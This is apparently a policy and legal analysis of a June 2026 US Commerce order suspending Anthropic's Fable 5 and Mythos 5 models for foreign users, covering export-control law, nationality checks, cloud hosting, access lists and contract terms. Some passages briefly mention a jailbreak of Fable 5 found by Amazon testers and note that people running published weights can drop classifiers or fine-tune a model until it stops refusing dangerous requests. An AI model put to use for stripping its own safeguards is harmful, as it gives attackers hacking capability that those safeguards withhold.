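In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill 369 to 22 that would extend export controls to remote access and sent it to the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power, since Congress would not need to grant a power Commerce already had. Supporters of the bill said much the same. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), published 13 days after the June order, urged Congress to close a "dangerous loophole" in the 2018 Act.

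The government's best reply is that supporters of the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they are not allowed to buy. A customer who rents a chip learns nothing about how to make one, whereas Fable 5 might give its user controlled information. Congress also sometimes passes a law to confirm a disputed power, and a bill that only one chamber has passed does not change the law. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would still have to show that the model is a controlled item, because the bill defines remote access as access to an item already under US jurisdiction.

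Commerce's later behaviour gives the objection some support. In November 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule therefore controls the shipment of chips but not remote access to them.

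Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. Commerce's choice not to regulate remote access directly may mean it doubts that such access is an export, or only that it found chips easier to track. The rule also formally abolished the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which had put some model weights on the control list but which BIS had never enforced.

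### A worldwide order under a rule about particular countries

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order also applied to a hospital in Norway. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this basis "without precedent". The order also banned every export to every foreigner, which does not look much like a requirement for "specific exports".

Commerce can answer that an intelligence officer would hide that role when signing up. A Russian officer could open an account in Norway or pay a front company there, and the rule covers the risk of diversion as well as direct sales. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless) presents an export lawyer's case for caution, in which the government stops the deemed export first and judges the technical merits later. That is sensible if a deemed export is taking place, but it isn't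 evidence that one is.

The argument about diversion would also justify cutting off American accounts, which Lutnick's order formally left alone, because a foreign spy who can pose as a Norwegian can also pose as an American. If spies can disguise themselves that easily, a ban based on nationality would not stop them, and if they can't, a ban on the listed countries would have been enough. The order makes more sense as a way to get Fable 5 offline, which Lutnick reportedly wanted, but section 744.22 was not written for that purpose.

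### Is a model protected speech?

The digital-rights group EFF objects to the order under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s, it challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that computer code can be protected speech. It argues that people need access to AI models to express themselves, and that the government should not restrict that access without clear and fair standards.

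Software remained subject to export controls after those cases. The debates that followed settled that the government can control intangible code, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). For example, a 2014 BIS opinion dealt with encryption software that still needed a licence for some foreign governments. The comparison with Anthropic is also imperfect because the 1990s disputes were about publishing code, whereas Anthropic keeps its model secret and sells the use of it. Users who write or do research with Fable 5 may have a stronger free speech claim than the company.

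Export law's own protections may be more useful to Anthropic. The regulations exempt software already widely available to the public, and Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence. If using Fable 5 over the internet counts as receiving it, then Anthropic had already distributed it to the public and the exemption might apply; if it doesn't count, there was no export. Commerce might avoid this problem by arguing that each answer releases a little technology without making the whole model public. The exemption would not cover Mythos 5, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners.

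Another limit comes from sanctions law, which prevents the government from blocking "informational materials", a category meant to protect the exchange of ideas. The Harvard essay describes this as a limit that the export regulations lack, but the commerce secretary cannot use section 4817 of the 2018 Act, one of Lutnick's two grounds, against anything that sanctions law protects. A court would still have to decide whether a hosted model, or its answers, counts as informational material.

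This is also one reason sanctions law might not have served the government better. The Treasury already uses sanctions law to keep some cloud services from Russia, so it covers services more clearly than the export regulations do. But a sanctions order would have had to deal with the same exception, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### One company singled out

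No other developer is known to have received a similar letter in June. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the rule of law requires the government to treat like cases alike, so Commerce should also have written to the other laboratories that sell models with advanced hacking abilities. Just Security noted that some observers connected the order with the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in February. Rozenshtein reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the order. This is weak evidence of Lutnick's motive, but it would help anyone trying to prove that the government was punishing the company.

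Commerce has a good initial answer to a complaint of unequal treatment. An is-informed letter is meant to single out a company, and Section 744.22(b) expressly allows BIS to notify an exporter individually. Different treatment is also reasonable if the products differ, and Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at building difficult exploits.

Hoefer distinguishes two ways for a government to decide which models need controls. It can control only models that add much to what an adversary can already do, or it can control every model that has a dangerous ability. He defends the broader approach, arguing that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

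But the broader approach would also have covered Anthropic's competitors. To defend a letter sent only to Anthropic, Commerce needs the narrower approach, which requires it to show what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can do that other models can't. Officials asserted that no other model was at this level, but they have not published a comparison.

### What Congress asked and what Commerce answered

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the process that section 4817 requires, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether it had tested other developers' models by the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether officials had asked the company to pause voluntarily,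 and what would persuade officials to lift the requirement. Full answers would have settled several of the disputed facts about 12 June. The members asked for answers by 26 June and offered to hear them in a classified meeting if necessary.

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee at a budget hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them in the same way before it sends an is-informed letter.

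That may be a sufficient answer for section 744.22, but it does not address section 4817, where the question is whether several departments had already identified the technology, with public notice. They could have done that long before anyone drafted a letter, but Kessler is not reported to have claimed that they did.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about the report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. A call could have prompted an evaluation, but the letter came only a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, so any new testing must have been quick. Commerce may have relied partly on earlier tests of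 the model. If so, publishing even a summary of them would make Kessler's answer much easier to assess.

The criticism came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His reply fits poorly with an order that took a product away from its users worldwide, but it does explain why BIS might prefer a letter to a published rule.

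### Why a developer may obey an order it thinks unlawful

Anthropic could have followed Phillips-Robins's reading and kept both models online, but the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that Lutnick threatened made that unwise. The 2018 Act also applies to people who cause or help with a violation, so Anthropic's executives, and perhaps the cloud companies that hosted the models, would have shared the risk. Obeying an unlawful order would lose Anthropic some sales, whereas defying a lawful one could expose its staff to prosecution over the meaning of the word "release" just as the company was preparing to sell shares.

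The order also took effect before a court could respond, since even an emergency hearing would probably have taken days. The sensible course was to comply first and then decide whether to sue.

By Monday, Anthropic had a reason not to sue. According to the Reuters story in Dawn, its technical staff were at the Commerce Department that day with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and Lutnick was holding regular calls with the company. The requirement lasted until BIS replaced or withdrew it, so the officials Anthropic would have had to sue were also the people who could end it soonest. Rozenshtein thought they also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and may not have wanted a second case.

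Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued instead on 23 June, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the 2018 Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). A week later, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited a new evaluation of the risks and did not concede that the order had been unlawful. American courts seldom rule on an order that no longer applies, so the withdrawal made a ruling less likely. In July, Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

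## What a developer can switch off, and for whom

Lutnick's June letter concerned foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic turned off both models in under five hours and left every other Claude model running, but it could not turn the two off for foreign nationals alone.

Every request to a hosted model specifies a model and comes from an account, so a developer can refuse all requests for one model, or all requests from one account, almost immediately. It can also block countries, as Anthropic does with China, though a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Shanghai appear to be in Seattle. A developer can't determine a user's citizenship from the requested model, the account or the apparent location.

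Switching off access also affects only future answers. By early June, the first Glasswing partners had used an earlier Mythos model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They would keep those findings whatever happened to the model. Likewise, an attacker who got a working exploit from Fable 5 on Thursday would still have had it on Saturday.

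### What a nationality check would need

Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that criticised the order, explains that people sign up for services like Anthropic's with an email address and a form that does not ask for their nationality. The developer also sees an IP address, which gives a rough location that a VPN can disguise.

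To comply with the order, a developer would have had to check both where users were and their legal status. Lutnick's letter covered everyone abroad, so an American visiting Paris would have failed the check. Under the deemed export rule quoted by Harvard Law Review, a Brazilian student in Ohio would also have failed, but a Brazilian neighbour with a US green card would normally have passed.

Anthropic already checks some users' identities, for instance when it suspects abuse. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, these users must provide a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie, which the company Persona collects and stores. Anthropic accepts driving licences, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* notes that in most states these do not show citizenship. Foreigners on visas can also get them. To confirm citizenship, Anthropic would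 have needed a passport or similar proof from each American, and many Americans have no passport.

Business customers are harder to check. When an insurer's claims system sends a letter to the model, Anthropic sees the insurer's account but not the clerk who reads the summary. That clerk may be a foreign national, or a contractor in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that a nationality rule could also apply to these indirect users and to autonomous agents. Anthropic could have asked each customer to promise that only eligible staff would use the model, but it would then have risked penalties if a customer's records were wrong.

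Customers would have had to do much of the work of applying the restriction. Hengesbaugh's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models* advises American companies to know which of their staff could keep using a model under such a rule. An employer might have to give two programmers on the same team different tools because one of them is Canadian.

Individual users would mainly lose privacy. Gizmodo reports that the chat service Discord dropped its plan to use Persona after researchers found the company checking people's biometric data against government watchlists. An honest user whose photo came out blurry would also lose time. A foreign intelligence officer could still borrow an American's account, and the R Street Institute points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad.

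Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* calls this a privacy paradox, because the order would have affected far fewer people if Anthropic had collected nationality data. The data would probably have helped Americans with personal accounts, but it would have done little for the insurer and nothing for customers abroad. Holding the data would also make the next nationality-based order easier to carry out, which some customers would see as a reason not to collect it.

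Soon after the order, Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) presumed that the order was the reason Anthropic's privacy policy now mentioned citizenship and nationality data. This is doubtful because Anthropic updated the policy on 8 June, four days before the letter, according to Gizmodo. An Anthropic engineer also said the identity checks had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic offered it to users globally and did not announce a citizenship check.

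### Who holds the switch on another company's servers

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, but Anthropic did not run all the servers that handled requests for Fable 5. Late on Friday, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a copy of AWS's status notice on an outage-tracking site, lists the event as "minor", presumably because the other models on Amazon Bedrock kept working.

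| Where customers used Fable 5 | Who operates the service | How it went offline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, Claude Code and Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic disabled it |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic, directly |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS revoked access at Anthropic's request |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, by its own description | Not publicly explained |
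| Google Cloud | Probably Google | Not publicly explained |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub, which calls a model hosted elsewhere | GitHub suspended it after Anthropic's statement |

The Microsoft and Google entries are based on one sentence in Anthropic's 30 June announcement, in which the company promised to "re-enable access" on both services and on AWS.

On Bedrock, then, AWS carried out the developer's decision. AWS did not mention in its notice whether its contract required it to comply, but it would have risked a share of the penalties if it had refused. The situation would be less clear if a developer wanted to stop a model for its own reasons and the host disagreed. The developer would then depend on its contract or on some technical control it had kept.

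A host or customer can also stop a model without being asked. InfoQ reported that one security researcher had already responded to Fable 5's data retention rule by publishing settings that companies could use to block the required data sharing across their AWS accounts. Any party that a request passes through can cut off the users further down, but restoring access requires every party to allow it.

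Customers may not know which model they depend on. Programmers often use an alias, a name such as "latest" that points to the newest version. A company whose software used one could have started sending requests to Fable 5 on launch day without anyone deciding to. It would have discovered this on Friday night. Greenberg Traurig told clients to search for aliases and backup routes, and to check whether a supplier might still be sending requests to a suspended model.

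In its own dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon, too, worried about remote control by a supplier. In June the supplier obeyed the government, so the control worked as the government wanted.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

All of this depends on the weights staying on a few companies' servers. After publishing them, a developer can take down the download page and close its own hosted service, but it can't disable the copies that people run on their own or rented machines. A government can forbid companies in its own country to offer the model, but users can still run it themselves or use a host in another country.

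Anthropic also could not have made its June repair if it had published the weights. It added a classifier, which reached every Fable 5 user at once because every request passed through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. People who run their own copy can leave the classifier out. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer has no records to check for misuse.

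In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four House members asked whether publicly available models, including ones with published weights, had the same abilities and remained unrestricted (the Office of Rep. Liccardo). Anthropic's tests suggest that they did have the same abilities for the tasks in Amazon's report, since Kimi K2.7 could do them. An order against Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could not have removed those abilities from anyone who already had the model's weights.

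On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of them publishes its model's weights, switching off the hosted models would mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules. A government that wants to prevent this has to act before the company publishes the weights.

Theft would have a similar result, so the hosts' security matters too. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog advertises Bedrock's protection for model weights, which implies that AWS stores copies of them.

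### Anthropic's own foreign employees

The order also applied to foreign nationals working at Anthropic, including those in its San Francisco offices. Axios reported that the company was affected immediately because many foreign-born employees needed the models for their work. LBC's report, which draws on Reuters, names three prominent people at Anthropic who were born abroad: the co-founder Chris Olah, the researcher Andrej Karpathy and the philosopher Amanda Askell. Reuters could not determine their citizenship, and any of them may since have become American. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to say whether such staff would lose access.

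Anthropic could check nationality much more easily among its employees than among its customers. American employers must verify each new employee's right to work, so it would already have had much of the information it needed. It could in principle have kept the models running internally for Americans and permanent residents while it worked on the new classifier. There is no public information on whether it did so or how many people it had to exclude.

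Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not address Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown. For the next four days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

The same letter exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. This removed most of the difficulty of checking nationality, because Anthropic only had to recognise an organisation's account. But somebody had to decide which organisations to list.

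### How the government came to share the access list

Anthropic began Project Glasswing by choosing the members itself, with advice from security agencies. Within three months, the commerce secretary was approving them.

| Date in 2026 | Who was to have access | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| April | 12 American firms, then about 40 more | Security agencies advised on the additions |
| About 30 April | A proposed 70 more, for roughly 120 in total | The White House objected |
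| May, approximately | A list of 111 further organisations | The administration approved it |
| By early June | About 50 others | Officials learned of them from Anthropic, then had one removed |
| 26 June | Organisations in an annex to Lutnick's letter | Lutnick approved them and could change the list "at any time" |

The April objection concerned both security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing further members with the government. Officials then approved a longer list than the one they had opposed, so the talks apparently had some effect.

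The roughly 50 later additions did more damage. SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* summarises a Washington Post report in which White House officials said that Anthropic did not name the added organisations for several days and that the administration then began considering export controls. No known rule at the time required Anthropic to get approval for Glasswing members, but officials who had just approved 111 names could reasonably feel that the company had bypassed them.

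On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries and said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks. The announcement probably covered both the 111 and the 50, since their sum is close to that figure. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders can't check which of them the government had approved.

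Anthropic had reason to hurry because it expected attackers to have similar models within a year and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would need strong defensive tools. Officials were more worried that one badly chosen member would leak access to a rival state. Adding members to the list reduces the danger from attackers but makes such a leak more likely.

### SK Telecom

One of the new members was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. Wired identified it as the company the White House told Anthropic to cut off, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Wired reported that Anthropic complied immediately and that nobody had threatened export controls at that point.

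SK Telecom denied the suspicion, telling Asia Business Daily that "there is no basis for considering our company to be linked with China" (*Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*). South Korea's other two large operators also denied involvement. KT said it had found no such issue in an internal review, and LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos.

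The published figures mostly favour SK Telecom. Tom's Hardware found that the company earned about $1.9m in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. It sold its stake of about 6.6% in the state-owned operator China Unicom in 2009, but still has about $17m invested in a joint venture the two companies formed. "No link" is too strong if it means no business at all, but these are small sums for a national operator.

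Tom's Hardware attributes the concern to the parent company, SK Group, which has large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. But the chipmaker SK hynix belongs to the same group and received Mythos access in the same expansion, and none of these reports mentions the government asking Anthropic to remove it. Officials have not published a reason. They may have had specific intelligence about SK Telecom, or may have worried more about a company that carries other people's communications.

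The episode may also be the source of the report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, a connection Gizmodo made. If so, the supposed breach was Anthropic giving access to a customer that the White House distrusted. Anthropic did not treat SK Telecom as a danger afterwards, and named it among its local partners when it opened an office in Seoul on 17 June.

On 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials to expand Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners, although no export order required this any longer. The government had not explained how it chose organisations for the list, according to the German broadcaster DW, so a company left out could not tell what it would have to change.

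### Amazon's several roles

Amazon was involved in nearly every part of the June conflict. It had invested at least $13bn in Anthropic since 2023, according to Herrera and Nolan. It also supplies chips that Anthropic uses to train and run its models, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. AWS sold Fable 5 to its customers. Amazon was one of the first Glasswing partners and used Mythos for its own security. Its researchers also tested Fable 5, and its chief executive told the government what they had found.

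These roles gave Amazon conflicting interests. It stood to lose from a long ban as an investor, supplier and reseller, though its resale losses would have been limited because Bedrock offers many other models. A plan to hurt Anthropic for profit is therefore hard to believe. But if Amazon had kept quiet and an attacker had then used the jailbreak against companies on its cloud, it would have been open to serious blame for knowing about the flaw and profiting from its silence as an investor. This is a plausible motive for warning the government, but nobody has reported that Jassy reasoned this way.

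Herzog's post contains the fullest public statement of Amazon's position. She wrote that companies and governments should be able to protect themselves before adversaries gain new abilities, and that Fable 5's safeguards were mainly meant to keep "deep vulnerability research" from adversaries. This is consistent with a sincere security concern. But she wrote it when the government was lifting the order and AWS was about to sell Fable 5 again, and she did not mention Jassy's calls.

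Amazon's conduct as a host suggests it did not see the jailbreak as an emergency. It knew about the problem by Thursday and could presumably have suspended Fable 5 on Bedrock, or at least asked Anthropic to agree to a pause there. There is no public sign that it did either. In its notice on Friday night, Amazon cited the government's order and Anthropic's request as the reasons for revoking access. But perhaps its contract limited what it could do, or the researchers and the people who run Bedrock had not yet agreed on a response.

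Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls, but they consider it almost certain that he knew about the bad relations between Anthropic and the administration. Amazon then stayed out of the negotiations, and one of its engineers told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that the company had "snitched". But Herzog says that testers at her company, Amazon, worked on the improved safeguards.

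The names of the other companies that called officials, and what they said, are still not public. The Decoder adds only that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, responded to the warnings by calling a meeting of senior White House officials. The callers' identities matter because a competitor would have gained from Fable 5's removal, while a bank that had used Mythos through Glasswing might have had evidence of its own.

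The government's motives are also disputed. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the Pentagon quarrel and said the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities, according to Albergotti. On the same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, supported the order on X and wrote that some things mattered more than "pre-IPO valuation". Her post shows hostility towards Anthropic in one department, but the Commerce Department issued the order, and no public evidence shows that she was involved.

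## Who bears the cost under the contracts

Under Anthropic's standard contracts, customers bore most of their own losses from the June shutdown. A business that lost Fable 5 might recover, at most, its fees for the days without service. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but those are rarely public.

### What the published terms promise

Anthropic promises very little about any particular model in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that use the API. It supplies its services "as available" and does not guarantee that they will run without interruption. It may suspend any part of them if it reasonably believes that there is a risk to the services, that the law prohibits it from serving the customer, or that serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore access once the cause is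 resolved, but it owes nothing for the customer's losses during the suspension.

Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end a contract for its own convenience, while the customer can leave at any time. The main terms set no notice period for retiring a single model and offer no *service credits*, the discounts many software suppliers give when a service is down for longer than promised. The *force majeure* clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing, is a single sentence with no examples, but a binding government order would almost certainly count.

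Even if Anthropic broke the contract, the customer could not claim lost profits or the cost of a substitute, or recover more than it had paid in the previous 12 months. The customer would have to bring its claim alone, in arbitration. A business in Norway would have to arbitrate in Dublin because its contract is with Anthropic's Irish company under Irish law, even though it lost the model because of an American order.

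Individual subscribers have even less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allows the company to suspend or discontinue any service without notice and caps its liability at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Payments are normally non-refundable. If Anthropic ends a subscription that it sold on its website, it owes a refund for the unused part, unless the subscriber broke the terms or, apparently, Anthropic acted to comply with the law. Removing one model does not end the subscription, so this refund does not apply. Subscribers in Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan can cancel for a refund within a week of subscribing, so someone in Seoul who subscribed for Fable 5 on launch day could still have cancelled on 15 June and recovered most of the price.

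OpenAI gave itself broader grounds for suspending business customers. The November 2023 version of its *Business Terms* allows suspension if the law requires it, or to prevent a "credible risk of harm or liability" to the company or anyone else. But OpenAI also promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. The current version includes non-refundable fees, binding minimum commitments and a 12-month liability cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to online terms. ConductAtlas also quotes a promise to "deliver the Services to Customer for the Services Term". A customer could rely on that promise if OpenAI stopped serving it altogether, but probably not if OpenAI removed one model among several.

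In a separate services agreement, OpenAI agrees to email customers if an update materially reduces what the services can do, and customers then have five business days to respond. OpenAI also uses "service credits" to mean a balance that the customer has paid in advance, and its *Service Credit Terms* reserve a right to suspend or terminate that balance. OpenAI promises individual users advance notice and a refund of unused prepayments if it discontinues its services. ConductAtlas quotes this promise beside Anthropic's no-refund rule.

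Buying a model through a cloud company gives customers little extra protection. In its customer agreement, AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function of its services, with exceptions for security problems and legal requirements. But ConductAtlas quotes a clause under which AWS offers other companies' models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that the seller's own licence may apply. The 12-month promise therefore probably does not cover Fable 5. Google's customers were in a similar position, because under Anthropic's terms for its models on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024), their contract for the model was with Anthropic.

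These terms are typical of the industry. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), by the UK law firm Bristows, cites a study by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, which found that suppliers often treat government orders as force majeure. The supplier then no longer has to provide the service, but the customer usually still has to pay.

### Withdrawal by choice, by request and by order

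A developer can withdraw a model by choice, at an official's request, or because an order leaves it no lawful alternative. Customers lose access in all three cases, but the developer's excuse for not performing the contract differs.

| Terms | Developer's choice | Informal request | Binding order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | A sudden suspension needs one of the listed reasons | Anthropic would have to argue that there was a risk to its services | Illegality and force majeure both excuse it |
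| Anthropic, consumer | Allowed at any time; part refund if it ends the subscription | Expressly allowed; same refund rule | Allowed without notice; no refund promised |
| OpenAI, business (2023) | No general right to suspend at will | Allowed if there is a credible risk of harm | Allowed |
| AWS, resold model | Mostly depends on the seller's terms | The same | A legal requirement removes any duty to give 12 months' notice |

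A developer that withdraws a model by choice usually avoids disputes by giving notice. If Anthropic removed a model overnight for purely commercial reasons, a business customer could object that none of the reasons in the suspension clause applied. The customer would still struggle to show that Anthropic had promised to keep that model. A negotiated contract that named Fable 5 would make the customer's claim much stronger.

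An informal government request is legally the most awkward case under Anthropic's business terms, because the law does not yet prohibit anything and a company that is free to refuse can hardly claim that events were beyond its control. Anthropic's best argument would be that a jailbreak is a "risk to or attack on any of the Services". But a jailbreak is mainly a risk to other people, and the phrase could mean only an attack on Anthropic's own systems. OpenAI's 2023 wording covers this situation much better because it includes harm to third parties. Anthropic's consumer terms avoid the problem by letting the company comply with government "requests or requirements".

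The June order gave Anthropic a strong but imperfect excuse. Lutnick had not formally prohibited sales to Americans, so a company with only American staff could argue that the law still allowed Anthropic to serve it. Anthropic could reply that it could not tell who was using the company's account. The suspension clause depends on what Anthropic reasonably believed, so the excuse would probably hold even if a court later decided that Lutnick had exceeded his powers.

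### An invented firm that loses its model for 18 days

Suppose a software firm prepays $60,000 a month for a model, then loses access for 18 days of a 30-day month. This costs it $108,000 in sales, net of any savings, plus $50,000 to move to a competitor's model. If the supplier refunds the days without service, the firm gets back 18/30 of its fee, or $36,000.

| | Prepaid, no refund | Prepaid, refund | Pays by use |
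|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $108,000 | $108,000 | $108,000 |
| Migration | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Fees returned or never charged | $0 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Loss the firm keeps | $158,000 | $122,000 | $122,000 |

The $60,000 fee does not appear as a separate loss because the firm would have paid it anyway. Even a full refund covers less than a quarter of the firm's loss.

A firm that pays by use stops paying when it loses access to the model, so it doesn't need a refund. If the firm has prepaid, the supplier already holds the $36,000, and the firm needs a clause that entitles it to a refund, which it would struggle to find in Anthropic's standard terms. It may not need a refund if it bought general credits, since it could presumably spend them on Opus 4.8. The firm is most likely to lose its money if it prepaid for access to one particular model.

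At $720,000, the 12-month liability cap hardly matters here. The firm loses most of its claim because the contract excludes lost sales and the cost of substitutes, whatever the total. A higher cap, which lawyers often suggest, would not help the firm unless the contract also let it claim lost sales. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), for example, recommends "supercaps", which are multiples of the ordinary limit for serious harms such as data breaches.

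### When an order suits the developer better than a request

In principle, a developer that waits for an order has a better defence against its customers' claims than one that agrees to a request, but this advantage is easy to overestimate. Suppose that 1,000 firms like the one above have negotiated refunds, totalling $2m a day, that apply to a voluntary pause but not to a compulsory one. With the developer's own hypothetical loss of $5m a day from the earlier model of the decision to pause, a voluntary pause costs it $7m a day.

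A three-day voluntary pause would cost the developer $21m, while an 18-day compulsory pause, which triggers no refunds, would cost $90m. The compulsory pause would be cheaper for the developer only if the voluntary one lasted about 13 days or more. If the firms had negotiated the right to claim lost sales of $6,000 a day each instead of the refund, that threshold would fall to about eight days.

A developer that expects a quick repair should therefore prefer the request, while one that expects a long shutdown has a contractual reason to wait for the order. In June, Anthropic took nearly three weeks to get its new classifier ready and the order lifted. But its standard terms gave most customers so few rights that refunds are very unlikely to have decided the matter, and there is no public evidence that Amodei considered them.

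### How the loss moves down the chain

The hypothetical firm's $108,000 in lost sales is the $6,000 a day that its customers would have paid for its product over 18 days. Whether the firm loses that money depends on its contracts with those customers.

If the firm promised a working product with no exception for legal interruptions, it has to refund the $108,000, and its supplier owes it nothing. If it copied its supplier's suspension clause into its own contracts, its customers keep paying and bear the loss instead. An insurer, for example, might pay for 18 days of automated letter summaries that it did not receive, while its clerks, whose only contract is with the insurer, read the letters themselves.

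In Terms.Law's *The AI Vendor Shutdown Problem*, California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov describes the software firm as "personally holding the gap" between its contract with the supplier and its contracts with customers. He suggests matching the terms, so that whatever excuses the supplier also excuses the firm. That protects the firm but doesn't reduce the total loss, and the people at the end of the chain are usually the least able to negotiate or keep a backup model.

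Further up the supply chain, the cloud host and the developer also lose revenue, but neither normally compensates the other's customers. A firm that suffers a large loss may therefore have contracts with two solvent suppliers but no claim against either.

### What customers lost in June 2026

Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which already answered Fable 5's blocked requests. The switch might take one line of code, but a programmer may still have to test everything that depends on the model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their promises to customers, their data-handling limits and any rules for their industry before moving work to another model. It also suggested recording when access stopped and which model they used instead, because a company would need that record if its own customers later complained.

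The research firm Forrester judged in *Total Recall* that large companies probably suffered little, because most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. That seems right, since the model had been on sale for three days. Forrester was more worried about a suspension after a year of use, or one that hit a supplier whose customers did not know which model its product relied on.

Security teams had more reason to complain. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She said the suspension shortened the time they had to do this before attackers fully adopted similar models. No contract would compensate a company for finding a vulnerability three weeks late, even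 if an attacker found it first. Stewart Gloster also warned that a ban on foreign staff could split security teams and push people towards less visible workarounds.

Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg Government that Mythos did not need restricting yet but that a later model might. The order interrupted work that could have helped the government judge the risk. The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

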